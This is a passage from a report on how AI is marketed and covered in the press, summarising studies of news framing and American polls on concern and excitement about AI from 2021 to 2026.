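Companies can also promote AI products directly through influencers. In 2025, Microsoft recruited some of America's most popular social media personalities to promote its chatbot, Copilot, to people under 30. One of them, Alix Earle, had 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok (Forgash, 2025, *Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle*). In one video, which got 15.4 million views on TikTok, she asked Copilot how to look younger, and it recommended a good skincare routine. She captioned the video "Copilot is my mentor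 & therapist" and added a tag that identified her as a Copilot partner. Microsoft's paid promotion used as a selling point much the same idea that had disturbed Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that people would confide in a program posing as a therapist.

Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, Yusuf Mehdi, told Forgash that influencers gave better value than traditional media, but he offered no figures. The whole campaign drew hundreds of millions of views, but Copilot assistants had only about 150 million users a month at the time, compared with ChatGPT's 800 million a week.

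Technology companies are also spending more on conventional publicity. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, reported that Anthropic had tripled its communications team over several years to about 80 people and was offering up to $400,000 a year for a head of product communications. The average American communications director earned $107,000. Technology companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reportedly spent more than $10 million on advertising slots at the 2026 Super Bowl. Angelo presents the hiring as a defence against growing public scepticism, so large publicity budgets may be a sign of low public enthusiasm.

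AI commercials suggest which doubts advertisers want to overcome. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy of them broadcast in recent years. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) found that their themes included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He argues that advertisers have a harder job making AI seem acceptably authentic, because people associate "artificial" with "fake". To do this, they show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy. Google took its fan-letter commercial off the air during the 2024 Olympics after viewers objected that a child should write such a letter herself.

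Serazio's study covers what advertisers chose to show, which is a poor guide to what viewers felt. D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *Did AI win the Super Bowl ad game* quotes Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, who said of the 2026 Super Bowl that people are "both intrigued and afraid" of AI and that brands handled this tension very differently. The article also describes some of the more spectacular commercials as a risk to the brands that paid for them.

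### Buying the programme

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show on technology and finance that runs for three hours every weekday. Its founders and hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from technology start-ups and had no background in journalism. They interview executives in a friendly manner and bang a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds. According to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), the show had only about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, but its audience included founders, investors and executives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among its viewers and had invested in Coogan's first company.

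Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in a published announcement (OpenAI, 2026) that the company had a responsibility to help create space for "a real, constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings. She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

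Altman said he didn't expect the hosts of TBPN, the tech talk show OpenAI acquired, to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Lehane gave a more practical defence in Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), arguing that the more independent the show was understood to be, the more effective it would be. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* rejected the promise of independence outright, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff whenever it likes.

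The finances support the sceptics. TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but its advertising business was to close after the sale. That frees the hosts from their old sponsors but leaves OpenAI as their only source of money. Semafor reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. At $200 million, OpenAI would have paid 40 times the show's expected 2025 advertising revenue, which makes little sense unless it was buying influence or the hosts' marketing skills.

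Company-owned media have a long history in America. General Electric sponsored a radio and television drama series presented by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started a short-lived technology website called Future in 2021. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among technology insiders. She also saw a risk for the company, because audiences may take a programme less seriously if they regard it as public relations. Axios asked whether executives from rival firms would still agree to appear. TBPN's audience is small and already enthusiastic, so OpenAI's purchase of the programme probably matters less to the general public than to investors and founders, some of whom go on to make claims about AI themselves.

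### Fear and hostility sell too

The pressures that make journalists rely on companies also reward them for frightening people. Newsrooms that need traffic will publish whatever readers click on, so Martineau's complaint about chasing attention applies to sensational warnings as much as to flattering product stories. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whom Nielsen cites, describes an "AI panic" in which journalists follow the rule that "if it bleeds, it leads". Many people in the industry agree with her. Nielsen reports that computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage and journalists' obsession with killer robots, although he reads the research as showing that positive coverage predominates.

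In *The Dangers of "Vibe Reporting" About AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticises a report on layoffs at Amazon that left readers with the impression that AI's effect on the economy was already getting out of hand. He says the report omitted almost all the relevant details. CNBC, which had led television coverage of ChatGPT, gave a less alarming account of the same layoffs, attributing them to Amazon's wish to remove layers of management it had added during the pandemic.

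Part of the technology press is openly hostile to AI companies. Defector's *Tech media propaganda operation makes it official, goes in house at OpenAI* treats OpenAI's purchase of TBPN as confirmation that the show had always been propaganda, and describes AI companies as destructive to journalism. On 1 December 2026, the discussion site Slashdot shared an article by Samantha Cole of 404 Media, an independent technology outlet, under the headline *'We Are Living In a Golden Era of Stupid Tech Advertisements'*. Technology sites evidently circulate mockery as well as praise. Publishers also have financial interests on both sides. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, while News Corp agreed in 2024 to license its articles to the company.

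Coverage of AI often combines fear and enthusiasm. In January 2023 Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* called ChatGPT "the world's hottest technology" and described both Altman's hopes for a spectacular future and the possibility that it would go badly wrong. One headline on the Tow Center's list introduced ChatGPT as a "scarily intelligent robot" that could do readers' jobs better than they could. The headline was meant to alarm, but it also endorsed ChatGPT more strongly than OpenAI had at the launch, without the company needing to ask.

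### Which incentive is stronger?

The evidence that AI coverage depends on companies is stronger than the evidence that it depends on fear, because Brennen and colleagues counted articles and sources, while the case for fear rests mostly on memorable headlines. But the count predates ChatGPT, and it compares sources without showing why editors chose them. It's possible that companies largely decide what reporters cover and when, while competition for readers shapes how the headlines sound.

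Many news sites show different headlines for the same article to different readers and keep the one that gets more clicks. Because only the headline changes, their existing results for AI stories could help settle whether promise or threat draws more readers. The results wouldn't show why an editor commissioned the story.

To test whether the need for traffic produces alarm, researchers could compare outlets that earn their money in different ways. If it does, sites funded by advertising should use more threatening headlines than subscription sites reporting the same event. If dependence on companies produces enthusiasm, an outlet that lays off its specialist reporters should then quote more executives and run fewer tests of its own. Researchers would have to record separately whether an article makes AI sound good or bad and whether it accepts the company's account of what the product can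 do. The "scarily intelligent robot" would count as negative on the first measure and uncritical on the second, so a study that measured only tone would miss how it helped promote the product.

TBPN allows a more direct test because its hosts broadcast for over a year before the April 2026 sale. Researchers could compare how often rivals' executives appeared, and how the hosts handled bad news about OpenAI, before and after the sale. Softer treatment of OpenAI would point to the owner's influence if coverage of other AI companies had not softened too, since a general shift could reflect the mood of the industry.

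## Did news coverage leave the warnings out?

The press does not seem to have left warnings out. They were common in AI coverage before ChatGPT and became far more numerous afterwards, though few seem to have concerned extinction. The evidence comes from content analysis, in which people or software systematically classify a large body of text. Journalists' incentives are weaker evidence, because journalists have reasons both to repeat companies' claims and to publish whatever alarms readers. Researchers disagree about whether the coverage as a whole amounted to hype.

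### Evidence of a favourable press

The view that the press was enthusiastic about AI comes largely from research on the years before ChatGPT. In *Media Representations of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Saba Rebecca Brause and three co-authors reviewed 30 published studies. According to Nielsen, they concluded that most of this research had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", meaning that articles mostly approved of AI and treated it as a business story. Because the review was published in 2023, it could include little research on coverage of ChatGPT. A Canadian report that Nielsen also cites found that technology news tended to be optimistic and that established media carried very few critical voices.

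Vicsek et al. examined one year of this earlier period, from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded 208 articles on 40 variables, including whether AI's benefits or its costs were more prominent. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. Whether the American press favoured AI that year depends on how much weight is given to *The Wall Street Journal*, a business newspaper that supplied 100 of the articles. Benefits were more prominent in 58 percent of its articles and costs in 27 percent. In the other 108 articles, from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, costs led by 46 percent to 34.

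Coverage can also be favourable without being hype. Vicsek's team counted a period as hype only if articles used grand language about AI's promise and the amount of coverage rose. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Coverage had also fallen since peaking in 2019. Grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product.

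Newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, drawn from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany). The number of headlines rose fivefold after the launch. One software measure of emotion showed positive sentiment falling by 26 percent and negative sentiment rising by 59 percent.

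### More talk of danger

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Because most earlier research had relied on elite newspapers, the study used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The 5,846 articles collected contained 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Software labelled the kinds of situation that words in these sentences evoke. The word "warning", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Linguists call these situations frames too, but they are much narrower than the frames Entman described.

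The average number of articles rose from 132 a month in the first six months to 842 a month in the next six. The share that contained language of danger, such as words for risk, crime or weapons, rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. But because there were so many more articles overall, the number containing such language rose from roughly 300 to more than 2,200. Warnings tripled as a share of all the situations the software labelled.

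A sentence about danger can present AI as the remedy, for instance when a program detects tumours or fraud, so two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Specific abuses, such as fraud, accounted for much of the increase, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of the sentences.

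Sanguinetti and Palomo found a more uneven change. They built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine headline features, such as whether AI is the subject of the verb, whether the verb normally describes a person, and whether the headline mentions a danger. The index rose 11 percent overall after the launch. It fell 7 percent in national newspapers and rose 61 percent in regional ones, which the researchers attribute to newsrooms that took up the subject suddenly and with little expertise.

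The large regional increase is probably partly due to a change in the mix of newspapers. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish daily with the lowest anxiety score of the ten, supplied 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before the launch. It supplied only about a third of those after the launch, when other regional newspapers began to cover AI heavily. This change would have raised the group's average even if no newspaper had changed its tone. Anxiety scores did rise at four of the five regional newspapers, by between 16 and 59 percent, but each rose less than the group's average.

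The index also counts some warnings as errors. Sanguinetti and Palomo consider it a misconception that AI is autonomous and independent of people. Their example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that people have encountered an "alien intelligence" that might destroy civilisation. A newspaper whose headline accurately summarised a warning about loss of control would therefore tend to get a higher anxiety score.

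### Why the studies disagree

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen reject the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI. They studied coverage in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage expressed fascination with ChatGPT alongside deeper tension and uncertainty about AI's future. The university's summary describes recurring themes but doesn't show how common each one was.

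The main studies measured quite different things.

| Study | Period | Material | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brause and co-authors | Research published by 2023 | 30 earlier studies | Overall findings on tone and framing |
| Vicsek et al. | July 2021 – June 2022 | 208 articles in three US dailies | Whether benefits or costs dominated |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Six months either side of ChatGPT's launch | Sentences from 5,846 articles on 18 free sites | Language of danger and human-like descriptions of AI |
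| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 – May 2023 | 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers | Emotion and "AI anxiety" |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 – September 2023 | Coverage in three newspapers in three countries | Recurring ways of discussing AI |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 – October 2024 | 31,252 articles in six countries | Types of harm |

Several of these methods could give different answers about the same text. An invented example is an article headlined "New AI finds flaws in banking software within minutes". Most of it describes how useful this is and quotes the company, but near the end a researcher warns that criminals could use the same tool. Someone coding only the headline might well mark it positive. A coder on Vicsek's team would record that benefits dominated but that the article also mentioned a drawback. The software that Ryazanov and colleagues used would probably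 detect language of danger, and Allaham and colleagues would list a risk of malicious use. All of these results would be correct, but a reader who knew only the headline result could call the article hype even though it contains a warning.

"Positive" can also describe an article's mood or its expectations. Paluch's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), measured the two separately in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The emotional tone became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, while language about the future became more positive. All the articles contained the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so Paluch may have missed later ones that mentioned only ChatGPT or language models.

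The dates of the studies also matter. Vicsek's study covered a year when there was a lull in coverage, while the second six months of Ryazanov's covered the most intense publicity AI had yet received. Quite possibly, most of the press was favourable in the 2010s, cooler in 2021 and much more alarmed by the spring of 2023. If so, several of these apparently conflicting results would be correct.

### Which warnings appeared

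Before ChatGPT, more articles mentioned doubts about AI's capability than any kind of risk. Of the 208 articles Vicsek's team coded, about 53 percent mentioned AI's shortcomings. About a quarter raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight, about a quarter raised bias and inequality, and about a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Nine percent mentioned unforeseen risks or a runaway technology, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Only five mentioned fear of mass unemployment, which surprised the researchers because it had been a prominent theme in the 2010s.

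Some of these newspapers even presented AI's disappointing progress as good news because it would preserve jobs. That reassurance holds only as long as doubts about AI's capabilities are justified. AI now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so readers have much less reason to rely on it than they did in 2022.

After ChatGPT's launch, warnings of present and near-term abuse grew fastest on the popular sites. Talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew only in line with AI coverage as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues found it in about 1.9 percent of AI articles both before and after the launch, or 15 articles in the six months before and 100 in the six months after. A reader of general news would therefore have come across the idea nearly seven times as often, though still rarely.

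These figures are a poor guide to how the press treated extinction. An article can mention AGI without mentioning danger, or describe a catastrophe without using the term AGI. Ryazanov's sample and Sanguinetti and Palomo's also both end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction appeared, so they include coverage of the March letter calling for a pause in AI training but almost none of the later statement.

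Allaham's sample runs to October 2024, so it includes that coverage. The team found at least one harm in 12,385 articles, or about 40 percent of the sample, and sorted the harms into seven types. Many of the harms were already present or close at hand, such as discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks. The socioeconomic and environmental type groups job losses with inequality, cultural effects and energy use. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in about a fifth of the American articles that reported a harm. That type covers both chatbots that break their own rules and machines that escape human control, so we can't tell from it how many articles warned of catastrophe. None of these studies gives a reliable count of extinction warnings after May 2023.

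### Whom the articles quoted

Companies supplied much of the information in AI news before ChatGPT. Of the 208 articles in Vicsek's data, 155 cited someone from business and 134 cited an expert or programmer who did not work for a company. Politicians or officials appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in eight. An article could cite several kinds of people.

The groups cited least appeared in the most critical articles. Costs dominated in seven of the eight articles that cited activists, 63 percent of those that cited politicians or officials, and 56 percent of those that cited former employees, compared with 30 percent of those that cited people in business. The sources didn't necessarily cause the tone, since a reporter writing about a scandal is more likely to call an activist in the first place.

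A source's stake in the product mattered more than whether the source worked for a company. University researchers also tended to be favourable about their own systems. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited nobody with such a stake. Reporters could still add their own criticism. Among articles that relied only on people with a stake, 38 percent at *The New York Times* stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*.

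Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that ten scholars received 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars. Women made up 6 percent of the experts in that sample.

After ChatGPT's launch, the popular news sites quoted or reported statements and mentioned leaders more often. Ryazanov and colleagues infer that executives and governments gained influence over the discussion, although they did not check who was speaking in each case. A count of industry sources would not show whether coverage contained more promotion or more warnings, because executives also warn about AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both signed the statement on extinction.

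### Differences between countries

The table shows the percentage of articles reporting any harm from AI that mentioned each of three of Allaham's types of risk. One article could mention several types.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
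| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

South African articles had a good deal about jobs and inequality, while Israeli articles had more about malicious use. Articles from both countries also focused more on discrimination. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain this, but they did not test that explanation. The articles are all in English, so they show little about what Israelis read in Hebrew or Indians read in Hindi.

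In some places, warnings may hardly appear in the news. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism but almost no discussion of risk. Readers who depended on those outlets would have seen few warnings to believe or reject.

North American news stories about AI, by contrast, carried more cautionary lessons than stories from elsewhere, according to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares regions by inferring the lesson that each story implies. But this pattern was strongly associated with a general tendency towards negativity in North American news. Part of the caution about AI may therefore reflect how journalists there cover most subjects, and readers used to gloomy news may not take another gloomy story as a sign of special danger.

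### Differences between left and right

The AI risks that American outlets covered varied with their political leaning, but not steadily from left to right. Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to sort 7,893 American articles that reported harms. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were most common in right-of-centre outlets, appearing in 40 percent of their articles, compared with 37 percent for left-wing outlets and 26 percent for right-wing ones. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 percent of those from left-wing ones. The right-wing group made up only about 6 percent of the articles, so a few busy websites could have strongly affected its figures.

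Outlets could also mean opposite things by the same type of risk. Some right-wing outlets worried that the government would misuse AI to make it "woke" or to suppress conservative opinion. Left-wing outlets worried about people using AI to spread far-right propaganda. Both groups would be counted as concerned about malicious use, but each would want protection from the other.

Coverage of safety and failures showed a similar contrast. Left-wing outlets tended to stress what AI systems did poorly, such as sticking to their own safeguards, an emphasis close to capability scepticism. Right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including the possibility that AI could wipe out humankind, which is a warning of existential risk. If the pattern holds more widely, a reader's choice of outlet affects which message they see first. But Allaham and colleagues illustrate the contrast with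 examples and do not count how often each emphasis appeared.

Paluch found that, in the month after ChatGPT's launch, the tone of AI coverage changed more favourably in centrist and left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence about coverage after 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Software rated 18.3 percent of them positive and 5.1 percent negative, and most of the rest were neutral. Technology executives and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI appeared often, and two of the five main themes were investment and market growth. A headline about a rising share price counts as positive but shows little about whether the press was ignoring risks, so the low share of negative headlines is weak evidence that warnings had disappeared.

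The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) has the advantage of manual coding. Of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, 47 percent were positive and 32 percent neutral. The institute recommends that journalists cover companies that don't use AI, and the technology's limitations, more. Because the sample includes only articles about business use, it would exclude most coverage of catastrophic risk, however much Danish newspapers printed.

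AI risk seems to have become a routine subject in at least one newspaper. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent of *The Wall Street Journal*'s articles in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. Vicsek's team found the same newspaper the most favourable to AI, so a business outlet can be enthusiastic about AI and still report its risks frequently. However, the study was designed for investment research, so some of the articles it counted may concern threats to company profits rather than to the public.

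*Perceptions of AI* (2026), a commercial analysis by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Its title describes a shift from AI as a productivity tool to AI as "strategic infrastructure", and it looks more closely at topics including military use and a backlash among young people. There seems to be no academic content analysis of the 2026 coverage yet, and no analysis of any kind that includes the autumn, when talk of extinction reached the main news.

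### Inevitable progress

A newspaper can report a warning in full and still weaken it by how it describes AI's future. In all three newspapers they studied, Magalhães and Smit found a recurring outlook they call "open-ended technological inevitability". On this view, AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but governments, companies, experts and citizens are still struggling over its uncertain course. The newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, so they did report existential fears. Magalhães nevertheless argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He thinks they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and release AI.

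Suppose a newspaper reports a researcher's fear that people could lose control of more powerful models, then moves on to how schools and employers should prepare for those models. Readers learn about the danger but not that anyone could choose to avoid it. They may believe the researcher and rank the problem high, but see nothing they could ask a politician to do. The warning would then have passed the first three stages and failed at the last. Entman described the same kind of omission in coverage before the Gulf War.

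Vicsek's team identified a different obstacle. About 90 percent of the articles they studied focused on present-day AI, which they argue can imply that the future will be much the same. Readers who absorb that message will probably doubt a forecast of catastrophe, while those who think AI's advance is inevitable may accept the forecast but doubt that anyone can change the outcome. Both studies included *The New York Times* in 2021 and 2022, so the same newspaper could have encouraged both reactions, though neither team measured how readers responded.

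Journalists can reply that they described the situation accurately, since it would be misleading to suggest that a halt was likely when no major government was planning one. Magalhães also accepts that technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. But a reporter can say that a halt is unlikely and still explain who wants one and how it might work. The comparison with nuclear weapons offers a precedent, because governments that once raced to build them later signed treaties to limit them.

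The assumption that AI's advance is inevitable hurts some warnings more than others. Someone who wants safety tests or help for workers who lose their jobs can accept the assumption, and it may make those requests seem more urgent. But a call to stop building more powerful AI contradicts it, so readers who think the advance is inevitable may dismiss the proposal as unrealistic before they consider whether the danger is real.

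## What do people think of AI, and how has it changed since ChatGPT?

More Americans have worried about AI than welcomed it since at least 2021. Concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, while news coverage of AI was growing fast. The national figure has hardly moved in the three years since, but young people and Democrats have become more worried, while people in their fifties and Republicans have become less worried.

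### Pew's yearly question

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Respondents belong to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults took part.

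| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The 2022 survey ran from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023, according to the question sheet from Pew Research Center (2023). The 14-point rise therefore happened in less than eight months. Online news coverage of ChatGPT did not increase much until January 2023, so the December figures are close to a pre-boom baseline. Pew changed its wording after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so the change cannot explain the rise.

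The timing suggests that something in those eight months alarmed people, and that a slow drift in opinion is an unlikely explanation. The cause can't be identified from the timing alone, because too much happened at once. Millions of people tried ChatGPT, AI coverage multiplied and included more talk of danger, and researchers published the open letter calling for a pause and then the statement on extinction. Pew had no comparison group of Americans who had missed these events.

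Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that concern rose from 31 percent in December 2022 to 47 percent among adults who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39 to 58 percent among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot also grew, from 26 to 33 percent, but this probably doesn't explain the rise in concern. Those who had heard a lot were less worried in December 2022, so moving people into that group from the other would have lowered the national figure slightly. What people heard may have become more alarming, or they may have tried a chatbot and disliked what it implied.

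Since 2023, companies have released far more capable models and promoted them heavily, yet the balance of concern and excitement has stayed level. This may be partly because of the survey question, since someone who is already more concerned than excited can become much more alarmed without changing their answer. The question also doesn't measure how people rank AI against other problems.

### Young and old

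The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been steady overall, but it has changed a lot within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. People over 65 are still the most concerned, at 59 percent.

Expected job losses are an obvious explanation for the change among the young. McClain and Park report that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. However, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expect job losses also rose slightly, from 69 to 72 percent, while their general concern about AI fell. They may expect to retire before the losses reach them, or they may be concerned about AI for other reasons.

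### Five surveys, five questions

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared Pew's question with four others for the research publication Our World in Data. The comparison includes only probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random instead of accepting volunteers.

The other four surveys asked people to judge AI's effects. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey, asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, and the centre repeated the survey in the summer. ABC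 News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an Ipsos poll that asked whether AI was good or bad for society.

| Survey | Month in 2026 | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac | March | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
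| Ipsos for ABC News | October | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the ratio is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and about four to three in the Ipsos poll. A journalist could accurately report either that 9 percent of Americans feel more excited than concerned about AI or that 42 percent think it is good for society.

The middle answer probably accounts for much of this gap. Someone who likes using a chatbot to write letters but worries about what AI will do to her daughter's career can tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited, but the Ipsos question makes her choose. The two surveys without a middle option got far more positive answers but only slightly more negative ones, which suggests that many people in the middle lean towards approval when they have to choose. But the questions also differ in subject, so this comparison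 can't isolate the effect of the middle option. To do that, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the sample and compare the halves.

People can be both concerned and excited about AI. When Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately, 80 percent of people were very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115, so at least 15 percent of people must have been both.

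Answers also depend on whether people are asked about society or about themselves. In the poll by ABC News and its partners, people said by 57 to 42 percent that AI was bad for society, but they were almost evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally. In the Quinnipiac survey, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of people with jobs were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

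### Why volunteers are a problem

Roser left out opt-in polls, which use panels that anyone can join. One such poll appeared to show that 20 percent of Americans under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, the figure was 3 percent. Pollsters can weight volunteers to match the population's age and sex mix, but this doesn't correct for whatever led them to volunteer, or for careless answers.

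Opt-in polls about AI can also mislead because of who volunteers. People who answer online surveys in their spare time may well use AI more than average, and frequent users tend to be less negative about it, so a volunteer panel could make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. Another panel could err in the opposite direction. Opt-in polls can still be useful for tracking change if the same kinds of people keep volunteering.

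### Gallup's dip

Pew's figures have been level since 2023, but in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Both pollsters use random panels, and Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 people in each of the last two years, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large.

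The two series agree closely about the young.

| Year | Pew, all adults | Pew, under 30 | Gallup, all adults | Gallup, under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 39% | 47% |

The difference must therefore come mainly from older people. According to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), the improvement up to 2025 came from them. Adults under 30 make up roughly a fifth of all adults, so if they became six points more negative while the whole population became nine points less negative, everyone else must have become about 13 points less negative. The same calculation for Pew gives a fall of about four points. Then, between 2025 and 2026, Gallup's older respondents became about seven points more negative, while Pew's hardly changed.

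Gallup's large middle group may explain part of this. Half or more of its respondents say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so a modest change of mood could change many of their answers. Between 2023 and 2025, "more harm" fell by nine points and the middle answer grew by seven. Many older Americans may have stopped thinking of AI as harmful without becoming excited about it. If so, Pew's question would have picked up less of the change.

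The later reversal coincided with growing fear of job losses. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce employment over the next ten years rose from 73 to 79 percent in a year, and reached 84 percent among those aged 45 to 59. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then fell to 27 percent. Gallup's survey is about business in society, while Pew asks about daily life, so Gallup's respondents may have had employers in mind when they judged AI's harms. Neither pollster tested this explanation.

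With Pew's earlier figures, the improvement in Gallup's 2025 results looks more like a partial recovery from a recent decline than a sign that the public was getting used to AI, as Gallup's data alone would suggest. Gallup first asked its question in 2023, so its series can't show whether opinion had worsened just before then.

### More use, less approval

Americans are using AI more but thinking worse of it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent, according to Quinnipiac University. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44 to 55 percent. The share who expected more good than harm fell by four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so the shift probably came more from undecided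 people turning against AI than from supporters changing their minds.

Part of the increase in use comes from how the question is worded. Anyone who has ever used AI for research can keep answering yes, so this measure should rarely fall. Annenberg instead asked about the past month, and the share who had not used AI at all in that time rose from 16 percent in its spring survey to 21 percent in its summer survey. Over 90 percent of the respondents were the same people in both surveys. The drop in use may be seasonal, since the second survey began in mid-June, when many students had finished their classes.

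People who use AI a lot view it more favorably. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were evenly divided on AI's impact on the country, with 29 percent positive and 29 percent negative. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent were negative and 9 percent positive. Familiarity might reassure people, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

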